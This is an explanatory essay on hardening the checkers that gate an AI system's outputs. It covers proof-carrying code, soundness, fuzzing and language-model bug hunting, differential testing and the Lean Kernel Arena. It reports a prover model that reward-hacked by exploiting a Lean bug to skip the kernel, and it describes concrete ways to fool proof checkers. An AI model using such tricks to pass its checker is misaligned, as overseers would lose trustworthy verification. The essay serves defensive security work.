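# Testing a gatekeeper's checker with the AI system it must confine

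## Gatekeepers, checkers and why an optimizer finds their errors

A gatekeeper is an arrangement that releases an AI system's output only if a separate program, the checker, accepts it. The checker applies fixed rules, for example to test whether a proof is valid or whether a piece of code stays inside a small permitted language. People then don't have to understand or trust the AI system that wrote the output (the generator), but they do have to trust the checker. Like other software, checkers have bugs, and training a generator to get its outputs accepted will tend to expose them. The proposal is therefore to attack the checker first, with automated tools or with AI, and fix whatever bugs this finds before anyone relies on it.

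### Where the idea comes from

Gatekeepers predate concern about AI. In the 1990s, developers wanted to run application code inside the core of an operating system, where one bad memory access could corrupt the whole system. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that each application supply its machine code with a formal proof that the code obeys the operating system's published safety policy. They called this package proof-carrying code.

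*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) sets out the mechanics. The consumer, the party that will run the code, publishes a policy stating which operations it permits and what must hold before each one. A small program reads the untrusted code and computes a single logical formula such that, if the formula has a proof, the code obeys the policy. The code's producer finds that proof and attaches it. The consumer recomputes the formula from the code it received and checks that the attached proof proves exactly that formula. Otherwise, a producer could attach a valid proof about some other program. Once the proof passes, the code can run any number of times with no further checks. Tampering with the package usually leads to rejection, and if an altered package still passes, the altered code is also safe.

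All this depends on proofs being easy to check even when they are very hard to find. Necula's proof format had rules simple enough for a naive checker to fit on a couple of pages.

The main alternative to a proof checker is an interpreter for a restricted format, a deliberately limited language for outputs. Necula's comparison case was the BSD Packet Filter, which lets an application tell the operating system which network packets to deliver to it. Its designers defined a tiny language without loops and put an interpreter for it inside the operating system. The interpreter checks at run time that every memory reference falls within the packet or a fixed scratch area. Filters need no proofs because the language's limits and the interpreter's checks keep them safe, but they run more slowly. Necula's hand-written filters with proofs ran ten times faster than equivalent interpreted ones.

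Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) extended the arrangement to advanced AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their design has a world model (a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings), a safety specification (which effects are acceptable) and a verifier (their word for the checker). The AI system cannot act on the world directly, because the verifier must approve every output. They contrast this with earlier proposals to "box" an AI system, which mostly narrowed the channels through which it could communicate. Their design instead allows any output that passes verification.

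The word "gatekeeper" comes from *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a programme at ARIA, a British public research funder. In that plan, AI models search for proofs, and a formally verified proof checker decides whether a proof holds. The gatekeeper often checks a whole trained controller, such as one for an electricity grid, rather than a single answer, but it works the same way in both cases.

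In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second thesis, that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to building verification tools, but AI still does the search and the checker stays small and trusted. Ammann also wants checking to be fast and parallel, possibly on the same machines as the model that writes the proofs. This is sensible engineering, but it puts the checker within closer reach of that model.

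### Soundness, completeness and the trusted base

Let A be the set of outputs a checker accepts, and V the set of valid outputs, meaning those that have the property the checker is supposed to guarantee. The checker is sound if every output in A is also in V, and complete if every output in V is also in A. A false acceptance is an output in A but not in V, and a soundness bug is an error in the checker that makes false acceptances possible.

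Soundness and completeness are each trivial to achieve alone, since a program that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Designers of gatekeepers usually give up some completeness on purpose. The packet filter language excludes all loops, including the many harmless ones, because harmless loops are hard to tell from harmful ones. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) takes the same approach in a proposal for Lean, a widely used proof assistant (a program in which people write proofs for a machine to check). In Rute's view, a cautious tool may reject a few good proofs that it cannot handle, but it must not accept a bad one.

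Proof assistants are known for soundness because of how they are built. Users write proofs with the help of notation, automatic search procedures and small programs that generate proof steps. None of these needs to be correct, because a much smaller program, the kernel, rechecks the finished proof and decides whether to accept it. The trusted base consists of the kernel and all the other software and hardware that must work correctly for an acceptance to be reliable.

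Rute gave a two-line example of the difference. The first line tells Lean to temporarily use multiplication to carry out addition of natural numbers. The second states the theorem 1 + 0 = 0 and proves it. The kernel correctly checked that one times zero is zero, but the display shows a false statement about addition. Three standard tools let it pass: the build system, a separate program that reruns the kernel on the finished proof, and the command that lists which axioms a proof uses. Mario Carneiro, who develops an independent checker for Lean, raised another gap in the same discussion. Rerunning the kernel on a file confirms that everything in it is well formed, so an empty file passes. A gatekeeper around Lean therefore has to establish that the requested theorem is present, that its statement is the one someone asked for, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. The code for these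 tests is outside the kernel but belongs to the trusted base. Lean's own users disagreed about where that base ended. Some included the axiom-listing command, while others considered it a mere convenience.

The trusted base also includes the hardware. Necula proved that, under the rules of proof-carrying code, if a program's formula has a proof and the program starts in a permitted state, it reads only valid memory, and if it halts, it does so in a state that meets the agreed conditions. The theorem applies to an abstract model of the processor, and real processors can behave differently. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware.

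Restricted formats have a version of this problem. The interpreter is meant to perform only the listed operations, but the actual program has many more states than the format's designers pictured, including some that only a malformed or unlucky input can reach. Once an input has pushed the interpreter into such a state, every later instruction may have an effect that nobody intended. Security researchers call the result a weird machine, an accidental computer whose instructions are side effects and whose program is the input data. Suppose, as an invented example, that the packet filter's interpreter mishandled one out-of-range address. An instruction to store a value in scratch memory would then write it somewhere else in the operating system. A filter could use this to overwrite the interpreter's record of its own position and so build a loop, even though the language has no loops. Features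 that each look harmless can also sometimes combine into general computation without any coding error. In both cases, the format's grammar no longer limits what an accepted output can do.

### What optimization changes

Rare bugs are tolerable in ordinary software but may not be in a checker that stands between an AI system and the world.

Let s be the share of valid outputs among everything the generator produces, and let f be the false acceptance rate, the share of invalid outputs that the checker accepts. Assume that the checker accepts all valid outputs. Then a share s of all outputs gets through and is right, a share (1 − s)f gets through and is wrong, and the wrong share of accepted outputs is

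(1 − s)f / (s + (1 − s)f).

On a hard task, one output in a million might be valid (s = 0.000001), and a checker might wrongly accept one invalid output in a hundred thousand (f = 0.00001). Ten million outputs will then contain about 10 valid ones and produce about 100 false acceptances, so about 91 percent of what the gatekeeper releases is wrong. On an easy task, where half the outputs are valid, only about one in a hundred thousand of the outputs released by the same checker would be wrong. Bringing the wrong share on the hard task below 1 percent would take an f of about 0.00000001, a thousandfold improvement. If someone asks for a proof of a false statement, s is zero and every accepted output is wrong, however small f is. An incomplete checker, which rejects some valid outputs, makes the wrong share larger because it releases fewer valid outputs and just as many invalid ones.

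Random testing could easily miss an error rate like this. A tester who tried 100,000 random invalid outputs on that checker would have about a 37 percent chance of seeing no false acceptances.

The 91 percent figure is optimistic because it treats the generator as a source of random samples. The rate f is an average over invalid outputs drawn in some fixed way, and optimization changes how they are drawn. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded outputs more probable. If the reward is for acceptance, a false acceptance is rewarded as much as a valid output, and in the example ten of the first eleven rewards go to errors. The next round of outputs contains more of the same errors, so f, measured on what the generator now produces, rises even though the checker has not changed.

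A trick that fools the checker may also work for every theorem the checker is given, whereas a valid proof establishes only one and often can't be reused. A generator that can search deliberately and has the checker's source code needs only one such trick, so the rarity of false acceptances hardly matters compared with whether any exist and how hard they are to find.

In 2025 a prover model from the Chinese company DeepSeek produced "proofs" that exploited a Lean bug, through which an ordinary proof command caused the theorem to skip the kernel. Rute saw no devious plan in this, only training that tries millions of things and repeats what works. Chris Bailey, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that the model had apparently not learned to use the exploit everywhere, even though it was guaranteed to work. Training therefore tends towards exploitation but does not always lead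 to it. Rute replied that the public sees a filtered sample. A model that discovered Lean's option for switching off kernel checks would soon do nothing else, and its developers would never release it. That seems right, so released models are weak evidence of how often training finds such holes.

### Theorem provers and hostile input

Proof assistants seem to be the best available checkers for a gatekeeper, but proof engineers have warned that these interactive theorem provers are not adversarially robust. The design of the tools supports this warning, since their designers assumed a cooperative user who makes honest mistakes and wants to know about them.

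ACL2, an older proof assistant, lets users declare a "trust tag" and run arbitrary code, but they are then responsible for soundness. With a tag, a user can get the system to accept that 1 + 1 = 3. This feature is useful among colleagues who read each other's files carefully. Agda, another proof assistant, has a label on its public issue tracker for proofs of false, the worst kind of soundness bug because anything follows from a false statement. In early 2026 the label covered 74 closed issues and 9 open ones. Lean executes code while it processes a file, so a submitted proof could in principle alter the Lean installation that is about to check it. In Rute's discussion, Niels Voss concluded that in extreme cases the checking should happen on a separate machine that never runs the code that produced the proof.

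A robust proof checker may still be possible. One can fairly argue that hostile input has not been a priority, and that a small kernel is a far better starting point than almost any other software. Lean's reference manual now describes a tool, intended for adversarial use, that compares a submitted proof with a trusted statement of the theorem. The kernel long seemed to be the safe part, but AI attacks in 2026 exposed bugs there too.

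### The hardening procedure

If optimization against a checker will expose its errors, the people who run the gatekeeper would rather find them first. The procedure for doing this has five steps.

1. Search. An attacker looks for inputs that the checker wrongly accepts. The attacker can be a fuzzer (a program that feeds another program huge numbers of generated or mutated inputs), the generator itself, or a stronger model.
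2. Judge. For each suspicious acceptance, a person or a second program decides whether it really was wrong.
3. Repair. Someone patches the checker and confirms that valid outputs still pass.
4. Repeat. The attacker starts again on the patched version, because patches bring bugs of their own.
5. Stop, under a rule agreed in advance, such as a fixed amount of search without a new false acceptance.

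The proposal to test a gatekeeper's checker with the AI system it must confine has no single author. Dalrymple and colleagues include fuzzing in their scale of verification methods, but as a way to test the AI system rather than the checker, and they rate it well below proof. In 2025, Rute proposed targeting the checker. Rute called for an official tool with a written specification, so that others can build independent versions, and asked Lean's developers to treat any false acceptance as seriously as a kernel bug. More recent versions automate the work with a hacker–fixer loop, in which one model attacks the checker and another patches it.

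Rute's discussion included a small round of the procedure, done by hand. Rute asked Carneiro whether he could break SafeVerify, a volunteer-built tool for checking untrusted Lean proofs. Carneiro read the code and found that it trusted any file the submission imported, so an attacker could put anything in an imported file they controlled. The tool's author explained that submissions so far had been single files, and suggested rechecking all imports except those on a list of trusted libraries. The search, the judgement and the proposed repair took less than a day. Carneiro also said that a formal specification for SafeVerify would be hard to write, and without one the judging step has no firm standard.

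Bailey objected that replaying a whole library through the kernel suits a high-profile result but is too slow for a training loop. Rute's answer was to use quick checks routinely and slow ones occasionally. Most of the optimization then acts on the quick check, so it needs hardening at least as much as the slow one.

A deeper objection to testing the checker comes from the case for gatekeepers itself. Dalrymple and colleagues reject testing as a basis for strong guarantees about AI systems because testers can miss serious failures and an adversary may be better at finding dangerous inputs. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The same objection could apply to attacking a checker until no more errors turn up. The best answer is that a proof checker can be a few hundred lines that people wrote and can read,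 it follows fixed rules, and a repair to it stays in place, none of which holds for a large neural network. This answer is persuasive for a bare kernel, but it becomes weaker with every parser, import rule and statement comparison added to the trusted base.

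## Searching for false acceptances: fuzzers and language-model agents

The hardening procedure starts with a search for an output that the checker wrongly accepts. Nobody can try every possible output, so the result depends on how the attacker picks the ones to try. Fuzzers pick largely by chance and make up for it by trying outputs quickly. Language-model agents try far fewer outputs, but they can read the checker's code and work out where it might be wrong.

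An invented checker makes it easier to compare fuzzers and language-model agents. It reads proofs made of numbered lines, each with a formula and a reason. One permitted reason is that the formula repeats an earlier line. The programmer forgot to test that the cited line comes earlier, and the program loads the whole file into a table before it starts checking. A one-line proof can therefore state that 0 = 1 "because it repeats line 1". The checker looks up line 1, finds the same formula there and accepts the proof.

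### How fuzzers make inputs

In 1990, Barton Miller and colleagues coined the word "fuzz" for a program that sent streams of random characters to other programs. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) describes the loop that modern fuzzers share. The fuzzer picks a starting point, generates inputs from it and runs the target program on them. A program called a bug oracle then checks whether each run broke a rule that the target must obey. Some fuzzers also use what happened in the run to choose the next starting point. The only rule early fuzzers checked was that the target must not crash.

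Random mutation starts from a valid input, the seed, and makes small changes to it. For the invented checker, a seed might be a ten-line proof in which line 7 repeats line 3 and cites it. Most random changes will make the file unreadable to the checker. But a mutation might change the cited line number from 3 to 7, so that line 7 cites itself, and the checker will accept the proof. The fuzzer has then triggered the bug but records nothing, because the checker accepted the proof without crashing.

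Grammar-based generation builds inputs from the rules of the format, so every file gets past the parser (the part of the program that reads the text and works out its structure). But a grammar doesn't encode meaning, so when it produces a line that cites another line, the two formulas will rarely match, and the checker will correctly reject nearly every file. More elaborate generators keep track of names and types so that their files get further through the checker.

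A coverage-guided fuzzer adds probes to the target that record which parts of the code run. It keeps any input that reaches new code and mutates that one next, so it can get past a series of tests one at a time. Manès and colleagues call this grey-box fuzzing, since the fuzzer gets some information from inside the program without analysing what the code means. Coverage would not help with the self-citing line. The checker runs the same code whether or not the cited line comes earlier, so the fuzzer would discard the crucial input for reaching no new code.

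White-box fuzzers analyse the program's code. Their usual technique, symbolic execution, treats the input as a set of unknowns, collects the conditions under which the program takes a given path, and uses a solver to find an input that meets them. This can find a value that random mutation would almost never hit, but each attempt takes much more computation.

Nauta, Gerhold and Huisman (2026), in *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers*, tried several of these strategies on a real verification tool. Their fuzzer, AValAnCHE, tests VerCors, which tries to prove that a program meets the specification written into it. They measured how much of VerCors's code each strategy exercised in five minutes. Coverage guidance without a grammar did badly and found no bugs, because the parser immediately rejected most of its inputs. Grammar-based inputs kept reaching new code. Adding coverage feedback to the grammar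 slightly slowed progress, because the probes took more time than their information saved. A generator that also made its programs correctly typed covered a lot of code with its first inputs but hardly improved after that.

The errors AValAnCHE found in VerCors include a crash on an empty enumeration and a C++ parser failure on names made up only of the letters u and l. Nauta and colleagues doubt that code review or ordinary tests would have caught the parser failure. They also fuzzed other verifiers and found three problems in VeriFast, two of them new, and one known bug in Viper. They found nothing in Dafny, perhaps because other researchers had already built dedicated testing tools for it.

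None of these bugs is a false acceptance. Nauta and colleagues did not look for unsoundness, and they switched off the back end, which decides whether the proof goes through. Bugs like these would not harm a gatekeeper that treats every crash as a rejection, although it would lose some valid outputs. The results still show how far fuzzing gets into such a tool. Even the strategies that worked found mostly shallow errors, with short triggers and obvious causes.

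### Why logic errors escape

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as a violation of one of the implicit rules, or invariants, that govern how software should work. The invented checker breaks the invariant that citations point backwards. Most false acceptances in a proof checker are probably logic bugs. The program runs normally but prints the wrong verdict, so a fuzzer that looks for crashes doesn't detect the error. Logic bugs also make the search harder to steer, which is a separate problem from recognizing a wrong verdict.

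*Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) describes a bug in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. One of V8's compilers stored a count in a 16-bit field, which holds values only up to 65,535, so a count of 66,000 wrapped around to 464. Later parts of the compiler used the smaller number, and an attacker could use the mismatch to reach memory outside the permitted range. To trigger the bug, a program needed two branch tables of 33,000 entries each, all leading to the same place. A program with 60,000 entries exercises much the same code as one with 66,000, so coverage gives a fuzzer almost no sign that it is getting close.

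Park and Yun's system, AFuzz, found the bug by starting from an old one in another of V8's compilers, where a JavaScript function with about 65,000 local variables overflowed a 16-bit count. Google's own bug-finding agent had discovered the old bug, but the new one had remained undetected. The two bugs have the same cause, but they are in different compilers and their triggers are in different languages, so no plausible series of mutations leads from one trigger to the other. AFuzz instead gives the old bug to a language-model agent, which works out the cause, looks for other places where the same mistake could occur, and writes a test program for each.

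In about a month, AFuzz found 37 distinct bugs in V8. It had used about 750 of the 3,146 past bugs collected as seeds when the budget ran out. A newly written checker won't have the record of past bugs that this method needs, but bugs from a similar program may work as seeds, since those from V8 also led to 18 distinct bugs in the JavaScript engines of Firefox and Safari. Agda's public list of past proofs of false could presumably provide seeds for testing a new proof checker.

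### From writing tests to reading the checker

Language models can do much smaller jobs in a search. In the simplest arrangement, a model writes test inputs for an ordinary fuzzer, which still decides what to keep. A model can also write the fuzzer itself or its harness, the small program that feeds inputs to the part under test. SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit* describes a search for bugs in an Nvidia compiler. Language models wrote the whole fuzzer, and its human owner never looked at the code. The models chose which instructions were safe to combine and cut each failing test down to a minimal one. After each bug, they changed the fuzzer so that it wouldn't keep finding the same one, a tedious job that used to take up much of a person's time.

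The model can also propose the rules to test. In property-based testing, a person states a property that should hold for all inputs of some kind, and a tool searches for a counterexample. For a proof checker, one such property is that saving a proof and loading it again leaves it unchanged. The agent in *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) infers such properties from Python code and its documentation, then writes and runs the tests. It reported hundreds of potential bugs in libraries such as NumPy and Pandas, and Anthropic had people review them to spare maintainers false alarms.

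In agentic code review, the model carries out the whole search. It reads the source, forms a hypothesis about a missing check, writes an input that should exploit it, and runs that input. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes this loop in Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that Cloudflare tried on more than fifty of its own code repositories. When a test didn't give the predicted result, the model read the failure, revised the hypothesis and tried again. Given the invented checker, such an agent would read the few lines that look up a citation, find that nothing compares the cited line number with the current one, and submit the one-line proof of 0 = 1.

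The two approaches can also be combined. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* presents Code-Augur, in which an agent writes the invariants it has inferred into the program as assertions, statements that halt the program when they are false. A broken invariant then causes a crash, which a fuzzer can search for. On two benchmarks of known vulnerabilities, the combination found between 34 and 370 percent more bugs than systems that relied on agents. This looks like a sensible way to test a checker, since the fuzzer will sometimes expose the agent's mistakes about whether code is safe.

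### Anthropic's comparison of four methods

Anthropic's December 2026 study compared several of these methods on 21 logic bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. The researchers gave the model the source code from before the fix and asked for inputs that would trigger the bug. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, an input counted if the fixed and unfixed versions gave different results on it. Each method had three runs per bug, with up to 1,000 submitted inputs per run, and needed only one successful run.

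The researchers tested code review, informal correctness proofs, and fuzzing and symbolic execution with a language model's help. In an informal proof, the model tries to argue that the code is correct, and gaps in the argument point to possible bugs. In the blind trials the model had only the source code, while in the informed trials it also had the invariant that the bug violated. Both sets of trials used Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's own models.

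| Method | Bugs found, blind (of 21) | Bugs found, informed (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a language model | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution with a language model | 0 | 2 confirmed by the engine, out of 13 that the model found by reading the code |

The jump from 11 to 20 suggests that the model's main difficulty was knowing what the code is supposed to guarantee. This is fairly encouraging for testing checkers, because the rules of a logic are usually written down, while those of an image library often aren't. A written specification of the kind Rute called for would therefore help anyone attacking the checker. But in the informed trials, the model received the exact invariant that was broken. A full specification contains many rules, nearly all of which the checker obeys, so supplying one would probably give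 a result between those in the two columns.

The zeros for fuzzing also need careful interpretation. A fuzzer can produce 1,000 inputs in moments, but without crashes to guide it, it has no way to choose which 1,000 to submit. Projects like SQLite have also been fuzzed for years, so the bugs that remained for this benchmark were probably ones that fuzzers tend to miss. Fuzzing may still be a good way to find the easier errors in a checker that nobody has fuzzed yet.

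Newer models did much better. In blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the improvement could come from memory, because developers had publicly disclosed all 21 bugs. To test this, the researchers asked each model about the bugs without showing it any code. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 recalled none. Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024, but at most one of the eleven disclosed later.

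Of the nine bugs that no model recognized, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five. So most of the improvement remains when the recognized bugs are excluded, although the numbers are small. Mythos 5.2 found a larger share of the other twelve bugs (ten of them), which could be a sign of memory. But the nine may also be harder, since Opus 4.5 did better on the other twelve too, finding four, and it had recalled nothing. A model might also have learned something useful from a published fix that it can't recall when asked, and the test wouldn't detect that.

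The benchmark can't show what share of a proof checker's soundness bugs these methods would find. Nine of the bugs came from the database SQLite, eight from a library for PNG images and four from compression libraries. Such code transforms data, so a different output shows that something changed, whereas a proof checker answers yes or no and its invariants concern logic. The grader also relied on comparison with the fixed version, which doesn't exist for a bug that is still unknown.

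The researchers also searched current software for new bugs, and this part of the study is closer to the gatekeeper problem because several of their targets were checkers. One was the Linux eBPF verifier, which decides whether a small program is safe to run inside the core of the operating system. It is part of the modern successor to the packet filter that Necula used for comparison. Help Net Security reports that informal correctness proofs turned up more than 100 bugs in the verifier. That is a very large number for a program meant to keep unsafe code out, though some of the bugs may be wrong rejections or other faults rather than false acceptances.

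The same method exposed several dozen type-safety problems in the compiler for Rust, a programming language designed to rule out memory errors. In one case, the compiler falsely accepted code that used freed memory while staying within Rust's safe subset, a restricted format. Agentic code review also found a flaw in Caliptra, a security component for chips, that could let unverified firmware run. These findings show that the methods work on checkers, but not how many errors the search missed.

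### More runs, more candidates

A single search by one model misses many bugs. GitHub tested AI code reviewers on 219 proposed changes to open-source projects, with a budget of $3 per review. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2 percent of the critical bugs, while the best single-model setup caught 61.3 percent. Different runs of the same model also found different bugs. Anyone attacking a checker should therefore use several models and repeat each search.

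GitHub's cheapest tier publishes a finding only if enough reviewers agree on it, which spares programmers from false alarms. That would be a bad rule for a gatekeeper, because a soundness bug found in one run out of fifty is just as dangerous as one found in every run, and the generator may get millions of tries. It is better to run the checker on the suspicious input and see what it does.

Validating candidates takes much of the work. In a study of networking software by the security company Forescout, automated analysis took about 10 hours and produced 312 distinct candidates. Researchers then spent about 80 hours validating them and confirmed 99. Proof checkers have an advantage here, because an accepted proof of 0 = 1 is enough to show that something is wrong. Most candidates in a parser or an import rule won't be so easy to confirm.

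### What source code gives an attacker

An attacker without a copy of the checker can only submit outputs and see which ones pass. With a copy of the program, it can run unlimited private trials and add the probes that coverage guidance needs. With the source code, it can also look for missing checks. A black-box fuzzer would have to find the self-citing line among billions of possible inputs, but a reader of the code only has to notice that a comparison is missing from one short function. Carneiro found the hole in SafeVerify by reading the code.

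A public code repository also contains the history of every change. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 searched GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files, fuzzing and manual analysis found nothing. The model then searched the project's change history and found a flaw. An old fix is a useful clue because it records a mistake the developers may have repeated elsewhere. Every fix to a checker adds to this record, so after fixing a bug, its developers should look for similar ones before an attacker does.

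Keeping the source secret would remove some of these advantages, but probably not enough to rely on. SemiAnalysis found errors by fuzzing an Nvidia compiler whose source isn't published. The source of Lean and the other main proof assistants has been public for years, so a generator may well have seen it in training. Even a generator that has never seen the code gets a verdict on each of the millions of outputs it produces during reinforcement learning, and those verdicts may have been all DeepSeek's prover needed to come across its Lean bug.

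## Deciding that an acceptance was wrong, and differential testing of checkers

A search may produce thousands of outputs that the checker accepts, and the tester has to work out which were accepted wrongly. Testers call a method for doing this a test oracle. A false acceptance looks the same as a correct one. The checker would normally be used to distinguish bad proofs from good ones, but it is the program under test, so the tester needs information from another source.

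### Answers the tester already knows

The easiest way to be sure that an acceptance was wrong is to ask for a proof of something false, such as 0 = 1. If the fuzzer that made a line cite itself had started from a failed proof of a false statement, every acceptance would have exposed a bug.

The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* is a false goal of this kind, from a public site that tests proof checkers for Lean. In Lean, every new data type comes with rules for computing by recursion on it. A correct checker derives these rules itself and compares them with those in the submitted file. The test targets a checker that compares the file's rules with themselves, so that any rules pass. The file defines the natural numbers with a wrong rule for the step from one number to the next, which ignores the previous result and always returns the value for zero. Under this rule, n + 1 evaluates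 to n when n is unspecified. Setting n to 0 gives 0 + 1 = 0. But the checker calculates with specific numbers using separate, correct code, which gives 0 + 1 = 1, so the file can prove 1 = 0.

A tester can also build an input so that its right answer is fixed from the start. This has worked well on SMT solvers, programs that decide whether a set of constraints has a solution. To prove a claim, a verification tool often asks a solver for a case in which the claim fails, and treats "no solution" as a proof. A solver that misses an existing solution can therefore let a false claim through. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist who moved from formal verification to fuzzing, describes a method called semantic fusion. It starts with two formulas that both have solutions, such as

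x > 0 and x > 1

y < 0 and y < 1.

The tester introduces a new variable z = x + y, then replaces some occurrences of x with z − y and some of y with z − x:

x > 0 and z − y > 1 and z − x < 0 and y < 1.

The result looks quite different, but any solutions of the original formulas still satisfy it. For example, x = 2 and y = −1 give z = 1, and these three values satisfy all four conditions. If the solver reports no solution, it has a soundness bug.

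Donaldson and colleagues tested commercial equivalence checkers, which decide whether a hardware design behaves the same as a program in a C-like language. Companies rely on these tools to sign off hardware designs. The group's fuzzer, Equifuzz, generates complicated designs that are equivalent to trivial ones by construction. Suppose that a design always outputs 5 and the checker reports that it is not equivalent to the constant 5. This is only a wrong rejection, but the checker usually supplies a counterexample, which often contains the value it computed, say 7. The testers can then run the checker on the claim that the design always outputs 7. If the checker accepts the claim, they have found a false acceptance. Equifuzz found several bugs of both kinds in major commercial tools, and the makers have since fixed them. Wrong rejections therefore matter to people who run a gatekeeper, because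 some of them clearly point to false acceptances.

Sometimes the tester doesn't know the answer for any single input, but knows how the answers for two inputs should be related. Using such relations as an oracle is called metamorphic testing. For the invented checker of numbered proofs, adding an irrelevant valid line and renumbering the citations must not change the verdict. Other changes must turn an acceptance into a rejection, such as moving a cited line below the line that cites it. The checker never tests the order of lines, so it would still accept the changed proof, which would expose the bug.

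Donaldson's GraphicsFuzz applied the idea to compilers for shaders, the small programs that draw images on a graphics chip. The shader language does not fix numerical precision, so a shader has no single correct image. GraphicsFuzz rewrites a shader without changing its meaning, runs both versions on the same device and looks for large differences between the images. It found bugs in every combination of chip and driver it was tested on. This method misses a bug if the program being tested makes the same mistake on both inputs.

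### Comparing checkers with one another

Differential testing uses another program's answer for comparison when the correct answer isn't known. The tester gives the same inputs to two or more checkers written for the same rules and investigates the inputs on which they disagree. A disagreement means that at least one checker is wrong or that the rules are unclear, but it doesn't show which checker is at fault.

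Klinger, Christakis and Wüstholz (2018), in *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers*, applied differential testing to six tools that check whether an assertion in a C program can ever fail. They took 1,393 programs from a verification competition and removed the assertions. Their tool then picked an expression in a program and a number, and inserted an assertion that the expression never equals that number. This gave 25,960 variants. An analyzer could answer "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown" for each variant. "Safe" corresponds to acceptance, so the dangerous error is to call a program safe when its assertion can fail.

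The researchers sorted the disagreements in two ways. First, when one analyzer returned "safe", they counted how many others returned "unsafe", and ranked the suspected soundness bugs by that number. Second, they gave special weight to CBMC, which explores possible runs of the program up to a limit. CBMC can miss errors, but if it finds a failing run, the assertion can fail, unless CBMC itself has a bug. Any analyzer that returns "safe" for such a program is therefore unsound, whatever the others return.

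The vote alone was sometimes wrong. On one variant, the analyzer CPAchecker correctly reported "safe" while three other tools reported "unsafe" because they handled individual bits imprecisely. The researchers saw no false alarms when at least four tools disagreed with the suspect or when CBMC had found a failing run. For a gatekeeper, I would not settle disputes by counting votes at all, because a failing run or a proof of 0 = 1 is much better evidence.

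Many variants exposed the same underlying error, so the researchers had to inspect the results by hand. They found ten distinct soundness and precision issues in four of the six analyzers and reported nine. The developers confirmed all nine and fixed three within hours. In one of the programs, a counter ran from 0 to 100,000, and the new assertion was that it never equals 13. An analyzer called SMACK wrongly classified the program as safe. To save time on competition problems, its developers had made it replace large constants with smaller ones. Here it replaced 100,000 with 10, so the counter never reached 13. The developers had done this on purpose and left it in place, so humans, too, can evidently fit a program to a fixed set of tests. Five of the six analyzers had taken part in the competition, which had exposed none of the ten issues.

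Another group of errors came from shared code. SMACK and two other analyzers, Crab and SeaHorn, first passed each program through components of the same compiler framework. These components could, for instance, treat an uninitialized variable as zero, which hides errors that occur with other values. The C standard permits this, but ten of twelve professional developers surveyed judged such programs unsafe. The study caught these errors because the other analyzers worked differently. If it had compared only Crab, SeaHorn and SMACK, all three might have given the same wrong answer.

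Disagreements can also reveal errors in the tests. Donaldson recounts how researchers tested Frama-C, a platform for analysing C code, with Csmith, a generator of random C programs. They found fifty bugs in Frama-C, which its developers fixed. But Frama-C also exposed bugs in Csmith, which had generated programs with undefined behaviour when it was supposed to avoid them. In a later project, Donaldson's group compared a small formal model of a safety rule for graphics programs with the code that enforces the rule in the Chromium browser. Work on the model exposed soundness problems in the written rule, so a written specification helps to settle disputes but can also be wrong.

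Donaldson is not fully convinced that bugs in verification tools do much harm in practice. That doubt seems plausible for ordinary users, who would only encounter a soundness bug by accident, but it is a poor basis for judging the risk from a generator that is rewarded for finding one.

### The Lean Kernel Arena

The largest public comparison of proof checkers is the Lean Kernel Arena. Breitner (2026) counted five checkers in its February launch discussion, *Lean Kernel Arena*. By late November, the arena listed 36, including variants of the same program. Most are written in ordinary languages such as Rust and C++, but one is in COBOL and another is in TeX, a typesetting language.

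Every checker receives the same files of exported proofs. In November the files contained 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases on which either verdict is acceptable. The ranking compares checkers first on wrong acceptances, then on wrong rejections, then on speed on Lean's main mathematics library. A checker may decline a test it can't handle, and crashes and timeouts count as declining.

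The corner cases exist because Lean's checkers have no full specification beyond the behaviour of the official kernel. An early dispute arose because nanoda, the main external checker, accepted a "theorem" whose statement was not a proposition. Breitner agreed that nobody could prove a falsehood this way, but wanted checkers to match the official kernel where possible. Chris Bailey, nanoda's developer, added the missing test. Breitner reported that writing the test files had already helped uncover problems in two external checkers.

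The official kernel rejected all 97 invalid proofs and accepted all 150 valid ones. Nine of the 36 checkers accepted at least one invalid proof, and the worst accepted six. The tests target known mistakes and have known answers, so a perfect score shows that a checker avoids those mistakes but gives little evidence about new ones. The Arena also tests only the checking of exported proofs. Rute suggested a similar site for the tools around the kernel, with tests for tricks such as removing the theorem that the submitter was supposed to prove.

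Of the 29 wrong acceptances, 16 fall on just five tests about nested types, such as a tree whose nodes contain lists of trees. Six checkers accept the same invalid proof. Judging by their names, the six include two pairs of variants, so they come from four projects. The Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes one of the six as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts".

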